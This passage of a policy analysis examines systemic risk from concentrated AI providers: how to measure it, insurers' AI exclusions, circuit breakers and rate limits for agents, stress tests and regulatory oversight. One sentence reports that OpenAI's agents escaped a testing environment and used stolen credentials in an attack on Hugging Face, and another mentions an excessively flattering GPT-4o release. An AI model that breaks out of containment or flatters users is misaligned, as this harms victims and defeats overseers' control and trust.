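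Expected damage from AI failures is roughly proportional to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) if every provider has the same small chance of failing, failures are independent, and damage grows with the square of the share of users affected. Under these conditions, an HHI of 2,770 would mean about 28% of the damage expected with a single provider.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which measures market concentration, is the easiest of the four measures to calculate for AI, because market researchers publish estimates of market shares. But the result depends on whether it is calculated for software companies or for the models beneath their products. If ten hospitals each buy from a different software company, the HHI is 1,000 for the software companies, but 10,000 for the models if all ten products run on the same one. Concentration also predates AI. Cecchetti and colleagues cite figures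 showing that four companies supply more than half the market for financial risk-management systems.

### Did these measures predict the financial crisis?

Adrian and Brunnermeier found that a forward-looking version of their measure, calculated at the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that followed in the 2007–2009 crisis. Brownlees and Engle report that SRISK ranked Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns, Morgan Stanley, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac among the largest contributors to risk as early as the start of 2005. These results are respectable, but the researchers published both measures after the crisis had begun, when they knew what a good measure should show. Battiston and colleagues tested DebtRank on data about the Federal Reserve's emergency loans, which became public only after the crisis.

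Other tests were less favourable. Researchers at the Bank of France found that ordinary capital ratios were better at identifying which banks would lose most in a crisis than marginal expected shortfall, a measure closely related to SRISK. Stefano Giglio, Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt compared 19 measures with later shocks to the economy and got useful forecasts by combining them. A combined index might also work better for AI, but fitting one requires a history of crises, and AI has not had any.

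### The ESRB's table

Without such a history, Cecchetti and colleagues used judgment. Their table for the ESRB sets 11 existing features of AI, and two that may appear later, against the five sources of systemic risk described earlier. They mark each combination in which the feature creates or amplifies the risk. These are the clearest rows:

| Feature of AI | Sources of risk it affects | One way it could do so |
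|---|---|---|
| **Difficulty of monitoring** | All five | Firms and regulators cannot see indirect exposures |
| **Concentration of providers** | Four | A few providers become hubs |
| **Uniform models** | Four | Firms react alike to the same shock |
| **Untested legal status** | Lack of substitutability | A court ruling disables a major provider |
| **Inscrutability** | Liquidity mismatch and information sensitivity | Discovery of a flaw sets off a run |
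| **Loss of control, or complete reliance (possible in future)** | All except leverage | People can no longer develop substitutes |

The table is useful for deciding where to look. Monitoring affects all five sources, so better information about AI systems could help against every kind of systemic risk in the table. But the table doesn't estimate severity. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that a feature linked to two sources could be more dangerous than one linked to four. A court ruling affects only one source, yet it could remove a provider overnight. Their executive summary, first drafted by Google's NotebookLM, nevertheless lists the features "in order of importance". That order matches the table's, which mainly reflects how many sources each feature affects.

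### What financial authorities count

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, recommends starting with what regulators can observe. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes indicators for each type of vulnerability. The indicators for dependence on suppliers include the number of critical AI services that rely on one provider or a closely connected group, and the number of systemically important institutions whose critical operations use outside AI. Both would be more informative than market share because they count critical uses instead of sales.

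Market correlation is harder to measure. The FSB reports that direct measures, such as records of how AI models interact or results from stress tests, are not yet available. It suggests proxies, including how many firms use each pre-trained model, how independently AI systems trade, and whether prices move together more where AI use is common. It also found little evidence so far that correlations caused by AI affect markets.

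In early 2025 the FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half collected AI data every year, and none did so more often. Firms' participation is mostly voluntary, and they classify models differently. If two banks adapt the same supplier's model, one may report it as "third-party" and the other as "internally developed", which hides that they share it. Patent counts are an even weaker proxy. The largest US banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years, which shows their interest in AI but not what would stop working if a provider failed.

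Outages offer a more direct test. Cheng and others, whose research the FSB also cites, found that trading volume, return variability and the gap between buying and selling prices changed during ChatGPT outages. An outage removes a tool from everyone at once, usually for reasons unrelated to the day's financial news, so the changes show how much people had relied on it. Researchers could use the same method to study hospital waiting times or how quickly benefit claims are processed.

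The exposure indicator in Weistroffer's ECB feature covers both opportunities and risks, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a company is vulnerable. In a separate ECB study, exposed companies had share returns about 1.3 percentage points a quarter higher than similar companies without exposure and could borrow slightly more cheaply, according to EconoTimes' *European firms with AI exposure earn higher stock returns, ECB finds* (2026). The researchers classed companies as exposed if their quarterly calls with investors linked AI to infrastructure, products or productivity. About three-quarters of the calls that mentioned AI discussed new products or growth. Executives are much less likely to use such a call to explain what would happen if their AI provider failed.

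The ECB has detailed data on loans in the euro area's credit register. *Headwind or tailwind?* (Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues, 2026) used the register to study banks' own estimates of how likely each borrower is to default. As attention to AI grew after ChatGPT's release, banks lowered these estimates by about 5% for borrowers in industries highly exposed to AI, but the estimates became relatively less favourable to market leaders. This relative change helped to predict which borrowers later had credit problems. The register does not record which AI provider a borrower depends on. If it did, the ECB could add up the loans at risk from a single provider's failure.

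### Auditing how alike models are

Regulators could also test for shared errors directly by giving the same cases to the models that different firms use. For example, a supervisor could send 1,000 invented loan applications to two banks and compare the number that both banks' models get wrong with the number expected if their errors were unrelated, much as Bommasani and colleagues did. The comparison would have to allow for applications that are hard for any model, a problem Jo and colleagues examined.

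An audit of 1,000 cases would probably miss rare flaws. If a shared flaw affects one applicant in 10,000, the audit has a 90% chance of including no affected applicants, and a supervisor would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one. Testing on ordinary applications also reveals little about how models would behave in a crisis unlike any in their training data.

The European Banking Authority already has banks run their internal models on the same hypothetical portfolios, mainly to find banks whose risk estimates are unusually low. A correlation audit would instead look for banks whose models agree too much. The two aims can conflict, because a bank that adjusts an unusual model to match its peers makes the system less diverse.

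Frimpong (2026), in *Model Monoculture Risk*, sees the same danger in regulation generally, because banks may meet new rules by buying the same pre-certified tools. The paper proposes a qualitative index that covers models, market behaviour, and the cloud and supplier services that connect them. The index could draw attention to AI inside purchased software, which a bank may not list among its models, but it would not estimate losses in dollars.

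### Disaster scenarios

Insurers and their advisers estimate losses by imagining an event in detail. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has published several such scenarios with outside modellers:

| Scenario | Assumption | Time span | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloud hack (2017)** | Attackers sabotage the software that runs a cloud provider's servers | One outage | $4.6 billion if large, $53 billion if extreme |
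| **Cloud outage (2018)** | One of the top three providers goes offline in the United States | 3 to 6 days | $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion |
| **Payments attack (2023)** | A cyberattack on a major payments system disrupts businesses worldwide | 5 years | $3.5 trillion on average, from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion |

The payments estimate is so much larger partly because it covers the whole world economy and includes output lost in the years after the attack. At $3.5 trillion, it is still only about 0.6% of world output over five years. The estimate is a weighted average of three severities, so it depends on how likely the modellers thought each one was. For the extreme cloud hack, Lloyd's warned that the true loss could be anywhere from $15 billion to $121 billion.

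None of the three scenarios involves an AI model that keeps running but gives wrong answers. The cost of such a failure could be harder to estimate, because nobody would know when it began, and much of the loss could come from correcting old decisions, as in the Horizon scandal.

Real events have provided only a weak test of such forecasts. In the 2018 scenario, insured losses were $1.5 billion for a three-day outage and $2.8 billion for a six-day one, or roughly $500 million a day. At that rate, the 14.5-hour Amazon outage of 2025 would have cost insurers about $300 million. That is within CyberCube's estimated range, but the top of the range is about 15 times the bottom, so many forecasts would fit it. The daily rate is also an imperfect guide, because cloud use had grown since 2018 and many policies pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours. Specialists can't estimate the loss from a past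 outage to within a factor of ten, so estimates for a future AI failure are unlikely to be precise.

### Why correlated losses are hard to insure

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and has less than a 1 in 500 chance of getting more than 20 in any year, so it can operate quite safely with $20 million. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer still averages ten claims a year, but each year it will have either none or 1,000, and it needs $1 billion to pay them all.

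If investors require an 8% annual return on the money they set aside for claims, an insurer must charge each customer about $10,700 a year to cover expected claims and that return when failures are independent, and about $83,000 when they are shared. Few companies would pay $83,000 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

Insurers spread hurricane risk around the world, since a storm in Florida does not damage houses in Japan. They can't spread the risk of an AI failure as easily when customers in both places use the same model. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not one AI mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

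### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Older liability policies may cover AI by default because they don't mention it. Insurers call this silent cover. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions.

Many American insurers use standard wording from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. From January 2026, ISO offered three optional exclusions for claims "arising out of" generative AI, which Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes:

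- **CG 40 47** removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
- **CG 40 48** removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
- **CG 35 08** removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that insures products and completed work.

In July 2026 more insurers were asking state regulators to let them use these forms. Jergler interviewed Joe Lam, a Verisk executive, and Alana McMullin, a lawyer, but neither knew how many insurers had adopted the forms. Lam argued that without exclusions some insurers would refuse to cover a business at all. McMullin expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge extra for AI risks instead, since customers may avoid policies that exclude something nearly every business uses.

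The insurance market was still divided in the autumn. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report which found that most insurers' policies did not mention AI. By November, AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally's company aims to give underwriters evidence for pricing AI risks, so it benefits if insurers want to cover them.

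The wording of broad AI exclusions in insurance policies will probably cause disputes. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also expects coverage disputes. If an employee rewrites an advertisement that AI drafted, and the final version defames a competitor, the insurer and the customer could reasonably disagree about whether the claim arose out of AI.

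The ISO exclusions are also a poor fit for correlated losses. They apply to claims that others bring against a company, while the company's own lost income during an outage usually falls under cyber or business-interruption insurance. They also remove cover for isolated mistakes that insurers could easily pool. A limit on the total an insurer pays for any one event would target correlated losses more precisely. Lloyd's took a similarly narrow approach in 2023, when it required its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

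Broad exclusions for AI in insurance policies could make AI risk harder to measure. Insurers learn what failures cost by paying claims, and they will learn much less about AI failures if customers stop filing claims.

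## Rules and engineering that limit spread and speed recovery

Banks and power companies can't prevent every failure, so many of their safeguards limit how far a failure spreads and how long it lasts. Few of these safeguards have had a real test on AI.

| Purpose | Tools from finance | Tools from infrastructure and software |
|---|---|---|
| **Make simultaneous failure less likely** | Limits on large exposures | Staged release, diverse designs |
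| **Stop the spread** | Circuit breakers | Automatic disconnection, rate limits |
| **Keep essential services running** | Capital and liquidity buffers, stress tests | Spare capacity, manual fallbacks, drills |
| **Speed repair** | Plans for orderly closure | Rollback, accident investigation |

### Making simultaneous failure less likely

In a staged release, a company first sends an update to a small share of machines and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had first sent its July 2024 update to 1% of the machines it crashed, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of more than 8 million. The company has since adopted staged release for updates of that type.

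Staged release works best for faults that appear quickly and visibly. Microsoft's faulty July fix ran for more than three months before it failed, so a week of staging would not have caught it. Wrong answers from an AI model are also easy to miss. If a new model gives one dangerous answer in 100,000 and the first group of users sends it a million requests a day, it will give about ten dangerous answers daily. If users report only one in 50 of these, the developer will wait five days on average for the first report. Users may even prefer the worse model. Before OpenAI released its excessively flattering version of GPT-4o, small trials had shown that users liked it, although some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off.

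Engineers also use different designs for the same job. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight-control computer, with different processors and separately written software, so that one design fault should not disable both. But separate teams can make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 independently written versions of a program, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. AI models from different companies share errors too, so a hospital using a second model as a backup should test it on cases the first one gets wrong.

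EU rules generally stop a bank from lending more than 25% of its core capital to one borrower or group. A regulator could similarly cap the share of a bank's critical tasks that depend on one model. But a cap on each bank would not limit how much the whole sector depends on that model. If ten banks divide their critical tasks equally among the same four models, every bank meets a 25% cap, yet the failure of any one model disrupts all ten. Splitting tasks this way is safer than relying on a single model only if a bank can manage without a quarter of its critical tasks.

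### Stopping the spread

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, to give buyers time to arrive. American exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

Cecchetti and colleagues cite European evidence that circuit breakers reduce volatility once they trigger, and research finding that volatility rises sharply as prices approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, and regulators suspended it after it closed the market early on two of its first four days. Cecchetti and colleagues think markets full of AI traders may need broader and more frequent halts, probably run with AI tools.

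A similar tool for AI agents is a rate limiter, which caps how many actions an agent can take in a given time. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research institute RAND, recommends rate limiters for a company's own agents and for outside agents that it lets into its systems. If a faulty agent places one order a second and people notice after two hours, it will have placed 7,200 orders, compared with 60 if it were limited to 30 an hour. The paper also recommends narrow permissions, records that link each action to the agent that took it, and a way to halt a particular agent.

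Jackson compares these measures to firebreaks, because each company that adopts them also protects others. Scholars who studied infrastructure after the 11 September 2001 attacks worried that firms would invest too little in protection if their neighbours' weaknesses could still harm them. Jackson expects the same problem with AI and suggests that firms coordinate or governments take the lead.

Circuit breakers are harder to use outside financial markets because a single number, like a share index, rarely shows when to stop. A benefits agency could pause its AI system if the refusal rate jumped. If the system normally refuses 20% of 1,000 applications a day, a rise to 30% is about eight standard deviations, far too large to be chance. But this check would miss a fault that wrongly refused disabled applicants while wrongly approving an equal number of others. A halt can also do harm, because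 an ambulance dispatch centre can't pause for 15 minutes with as little harm as a stock exchange.

Power grids are designed to cut off some customers automatically to prevent a wider blackout. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a British transmission line, and two large power plants and many small generators disconnected. The grid operator had about 1,000 megawatts of fast reserve, enough to replace the largest single source, but the grid lost almost 1,900 megawatts of generation. Automatic equipment cut off about 1.1 million customers, which kept the rest of the grid running, and those customers had power again within about 45 minutes. Some trains took much longer to recover because a technician had to restart them.

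An AI equivalent would require operators to know what to disconnect. Jackson points out that a data centre may not be able to tell which customer's AI system is causing trouble, so it might have to cut off every customer. It may also be unclear who can order a data centre to disconnect a harmful agent, whereas firefighters have clear authority to cut the power to a burning building.

### Testing the grid rule on a hospital

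Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the system to keep working after losing any one major component. After such a loss, operators must adjust the system so that it could survive another, and in 2003 North American rules gave them 30 minutes to do so. Single components fail regularly without customers noticing, which suggests that the rule works. The task force on the 2003 blackout found that FirstEnergy broke the rule by not returning its system to a safe state in time after losing the first major line.

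Suppose a hospital uses one AI model to help read 300 scans a day, 60 of them urgent. If the model fails, the two radiologists on duty can each read 50 scans a day. That is enough to pass a test of whether the hospital can handle urgent scans without AI, but the backlog of other scans grows by 200 a day. After a five-day outage, it reaches 1,000. If the hospital can then read 350 scans a day, clearing the backlog takes another 20 days.

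If one radiologist also falls ill, the other can read only 50 of the 60 urgent scans. To follow the grid rule, the hospital should call in a third radiologist as soon as the model fails, before anyone is ill.

Under this test, a second AI product built on the same foundation model doesn't count as a backup, because it is part of the same component. Neither does a neighbouring hospital that relies on that model, because it can't take extra patients if its own scans are piling up. A single hospital could therefore pass the test even if the region as a whole would not.

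The N-1 rule works only if operators know that something has failed, so it does not help when the model keeps running but starts to miss one kind of tumour without anyone noticing. The hospital would need another safeguard, such as having radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's result.

### Buffers, and why nobody can lend a replacement model

Banks hold capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses, and liquid assets, which they can quickly turn into cash. The international liquidity standard requires banks to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. Òscar Jordà and colleagues studied 17 countries since 1870 and found that banking systems with more capital were no less likely to have a crisis, but their economies recovered faster afterwards.

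Banks' liquidity and capital buffers can become outdated. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, about a quarter of its deposits and far faster than the international liquidity standard assumes. Cecchetti and colleagues think regulators may have to raise liquidity requirements because AI could make runs even faster, and capital requirements because AI could make cyberattacks more frequent.

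An AI provider's capital could help compensate victims, but being able to do the AI's work another way, such as reading scans without it, is a more useful buffer. Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators preserve manual or older methods, even though they are less efficient and cost money to maintain. On a smaller scale, Jackson suggests that someone who lets an AI agent manage their finances keep some money in an account the agent can't access.

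A central bank acts as lender of last resort when it lends to a sound bank that has run short of cash. It can do this within hours because it can create money, but no institution can create a working replacement for a failed model. If a provider has lost its data centres but the model is sound, a public reserve of computing power could in principle keep the model running, provided the developer had shared a copy in advance. A model with a dangerous flaw is more like an insolvent bank, because extra computing power would not fix the flaw and would let the model produce more wrong answers.

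A customer can partly protect itself by downloading an open-weight model, which no supplier can switch off. The customer would need chips and staff to run the model, which may be less capable than the one it replaces.

### Drills and stress tests

A fallback is more likely to work if people have practised using it. Netflix switches off some of its own servers to check that its service keeps running. In September 2014, Amazon had to restart many of the machines it rented out, including 218 of the more than 2,700 database servers that Netflix used. Twenty-two of the 218 failed to restart, but Netflix reported no downtime. This is a single, self-reported success, but it came in an unplanned event rather than a drill.

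Drills without AI could also keep people's skills in use. But if an AI tool helps doctors find more disease, switching it off for practice may harm that day's patients. Doctors could instead practise on old scans with known diagnoses.

Stress tests estimate whether a bank could survive a hypothetical disaster. In 2009, US regulators tested the 19 largest banking groups and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. The published results helped restore confidence, partly because the government had promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise from investors. Other tests were falsely reassuring. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. The American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing their regulator's test until shortly before they collapsed in 2008, partly because the regulator had not updated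 its model of mortgage defaults for years.

In January 2026, the Treasury Committee of Britain's House of Commons said regulators should run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems (Reuters, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026). The committee accused regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden rejected that description on behalf of the Bank of England, but agreed that stress tests were valuable (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Bank was already analysing scenarios for AI's economic effects and working with other countries to simulate when AI traders might herd. The Bank thought financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that posed systemic risk, but that this could change quickly.

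By October the Bank was considering a test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). In November it confirmed that its 2027 operational resilience test would include threats from advanced AI (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). The authorities will also rehearse how they would coordinate during simultaneous cyber incidents. These plans meet only part of the committee's request, because a test of cyberattacks and disrupted services does not show whether AI traders would all sell at once.

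The results of any AI stress test can also go out of date faster than those of a loan stress test. A bank's mortgages are mostly the same a month after the test, but its AI supplier may have replaced the model by then.

### Repairing faster

The quickest repair is often rollback, returning to an earlier version. It works only if that version is still available and the machines can load it, which the computers in the CrowdStrike outage could not do. AI developers can usually switch users to an earlier model more easily, unless they have retired it. Rollback doesn't reverse what an agent has already bought, deleted or sent.

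If the supplier itself fails, authorities need a way to close it while keeping its essential services running. Large banks write plans for this, which are often called living wills. In June 2017, EU authorities sold Spain's failing Banco Popular to Santander overnight for €1, and its branches opened as usual the next morning. But in March 2023, Swiss authorities chose not to use the plan they had prepared for Credit Suisse and arranged a takeover by UBS with public support.

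Energy regulation offers another way to keep a service running when its provider fails. From July 2021, 29 British energy suppliers failed within about a year. The regulator moved most of their customers to other companies, the government funded the largest failed supplier until it found a buyer, and about four million households kept their gas and electricity. The transfers were simple because every supplier sells the same product through the same wires and pipes. A hospital that switched to another company's AI model would get a different product and would have to test it before using it.

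A plan for the orderly closure of an AI provider would therefore have to keep the original model running for a while. It would need to specify who could run the model, which data centres would host it and who would pay. These questions are hard to settle after a company has collapsed, as 2e2's customers learned in 2013.

Independent investigation helps prevent the next failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the country but can't write rules or impose fines, and American law bars lawyers from using its reports in damages suits. These limits make it easier for people to admit mistakes. The United States created a similar board for cyber incidents in 2022, but the government dismissed all its members in January 2025.

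People investigating an AI incident would need evidence comparable to an aircraft's flight recorder, including the exact model version, the instructions it was given and a log of its actions. Providers hold much of this evidence and may delete it. Jackson argues that after an AI incident, infrastructure operators need to find out quickly what happened so they can repair the damage and regain public confidence.

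### Can financial regulators reach AI providers?

Cecchetti and colleagues conclude that existing policy tools are "likely sufficient" to keep the financial system resilient, though regulators may need to recalibrate them. They based this on developments up to autumn 2025 and warn that larger changes could require an entirely new approach. Their conclusion is also less reassuring than it first appears because they say that two of the main risks they identify, dependence on a few providers and the use of similar models, may require fundamental changes beyond current rules for banks.

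The main objection is that AI developers are outside the reach of financial supervisors. A regulator can make a bank that uses AI carelessly hold more capital, but that power doesn't let the regulator inspect the company that trained the model. Reed, Austria and colleagues argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that regulation assumes a bank has knowledge and control that are now spread among the companies that build, adapt and use a model. Suppliers may keep a risk confidential or not know of it, and some risks arise only when several products work together. Reed and colleagues also think reviewing conduct afterwards will do little to control agents that act without human approval. They want regulation to cover the supply chain. Microsoft, a major supplier, helped fund their research.

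The EU and Britain have brought some suppliers under regulatory oversight by designating them as critical to finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage their technology risks and lets EU authorities oversee critical suppliers. The first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. It also includes data and consulting companies, and the criteria for designation include the effect of a supplier's failure on financial stability. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore read the law too narrowly when they say it covers critical suppliers only for cloud computing and does not consider the systemic risks those suppliers create.

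In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical to the financial system. Regulators can then make rules for them, demand information and take enforcement action, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. The first four designations took effect on 13 July and cover companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Google and Microsoft also supply AI models, but the list includes no specialist AI developer. The designated suppliers must assess their own compliance every year, and the Treasury expects to add others over time, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026).

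British and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on this oversight (Mondaq, *EU/UK financial regulators collaborate on oversight of critical ICT third party providers*). Neither system directly protects hospitals. British oversight covers only services to finance (Compare the Cloud, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*), although a more reliable cloud would help all its customers.

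Designating a provider for oversight does not prevent outages. On 20 October 2026, a Google Cloud failure in London disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the financial company Revolut and affected several other institutions, according to the FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*. Google Cloud had been under British oversight for only three months, so the outage is weak evidence of whether the regime will work.

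In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors dated 28 August 2026, the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern. The FSB can't impose rules itself, but Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of new models and told financial firms to make sure that they and their critical suppliers could recover from attacks (FSB, 2026). *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that he also called for better recovery from simultaneous disruption at several institutions and warned that many countries lack procedures for managing frontier models. *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) adds that firms should expect more software vulnerabilities and faster patching.

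### How designation can encourage risk-taking

People may take more risk with a supplier if they think the government will not let it fail. Before 2008, investors lent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at low interest rates because they assumed the government would back the companies' debts. The two companies grew huge with little capital, and the government had to take them over. Gara Afonso and colleagues later found that banks more likely to receive government support also had riskier loans.

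AI customers could react similarly. Suppose a backup costs a firm $50,000 a year and saves it $60,000 in expected losses. If the firm concludes from its supplier's designation that the government would prevent half of those losses, the backup seems to save only $30,000 and the firm cancels it. Customers might also see designation as a mark of quality, even though the Bank of England stresses that it is not authorisation. If they moved to designated suppliers as a result, the market would become more concentrated.

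Cecchetti and colleagues suggest "skin-in-the-game" requirements, under which AI providers would bear some of the losses their systems cause. This would counter the incentive to take risks, but they note that the law must first make clear who is responsible.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates developers directly, including those outside finance. Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, as the Act defines it, must test the models, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. These duties took effect in stages:

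- **2 August 2025.** The duties began to apply to new models.
- **2 August 2026.** The European Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
- **2 August 2027.** Models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the Act's duties. Companies that follow it should report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved. This could speed up repairs, but the Act counts such a disruption as a serious incident only if it is also irreversible, so a one-day outage may not qualify.

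The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The list omits shared outages and ordinary mistakes repeated across thousands of organisations. The Act therefore does more to prevent dangerous behaviour by a powerful model than to limit society's dependence on it.

Hacker and colleagues think another EU law, the Digital Services Act, identifies systemic risk better. It places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so its criterion is reach instead of computing power. But the number of users is also an imperfect measure of risk, since a model with few direct users could still run a country's ambulance dispatch.

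### The American position

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026. Bank regulators can examine some technology companies that serve banks, but during 2026 they left AI agents out of their guidance, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Its law focuses on catastrophic harm, so a long outage would not normally count as a critical safety incident.

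In September, 26 attorneys general, from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa, asked Congress to regulate AI immediately. Their letter cited an attack on Hugging Face that the company reported on 16 July. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that its own agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break in. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists what the attorneys general want:

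- federal oversight of safety testing
- government-led incident response with public findings
- safety decisions by experienced leaders free from profit motives
- international cooperation to pace AI development
- no federal override of state AI laws, and power for states to enforce federal protections

Public findings would come closest to the aviation model, because other developers could learn from each incident. Keeping state laws lets states act while Congress does not, but a failure at a national provider crosses state borders, and 50 separate investigations could slow the response.

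A Senate bill introduced the day before the letter's release would go much further, pausing AI research until the government creates a federal department to regulate the technology (Tyson, 2026, *26 state attorneys general call on Congress to rein in AI*).

### What backups and diversity cost

Jackson argues that countries should judge AI by its benefits minus the cost of incidents. Suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from AI but loses $60 billion to failures. Another starts using AI two years later, gains $80 billion a year and loses $20 billion. The second country nets $60 billion a year against the first country's $40 billion, so its cumulative net gain matches the first country's four years after it starts. This hypothetical example shows how spending on resilience could pay for itself even if it reduces the gains from AI.

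Using several models can also reduce accuracy. Suppose ten hospitals each see 5,000 patients with fractures a year. The best model misses 2.0% of fractures and the second-best misses 2.2%. If five of the hospitals switch from the best model to the second-best, together they miss 50 more fractures a year.

In return, a single failure no longer affects all ten hospitals. Suppose each model has a 5% chance a year of a long failure. An outage at all ten hospitals harms 3,000 patients, but an outage at five harms only 500 because the other five can help. With one shared model, such failures harm an average of 150 patients a year. With two models that fail independently, the average is 55. Splitting the hospitals therefore prevents 95 cases of harm a year but adds 50 missed fractures, which is worthwhile if a missed fracture is as bad as the harm from an outage. It would not be worthwhile if the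 accuracy gap were more than about 0.4 percentage points, or if more than half of each model's failures also hit the other, for example because both ran on the same cloud service.

Hospitals could instead use the best model for 95% of scans and the second-best for the rest. This adds only about five missed fractures a year and keeps staff at every hospital familiar with the backup. It works only if the backup's provider has reserved enough capacity for all ten hospitals to switch at once. Hospitals could also run both models on every scan and have a radiologist examine any disagreements. That costs more, but it could catch errors that either model would make alone.
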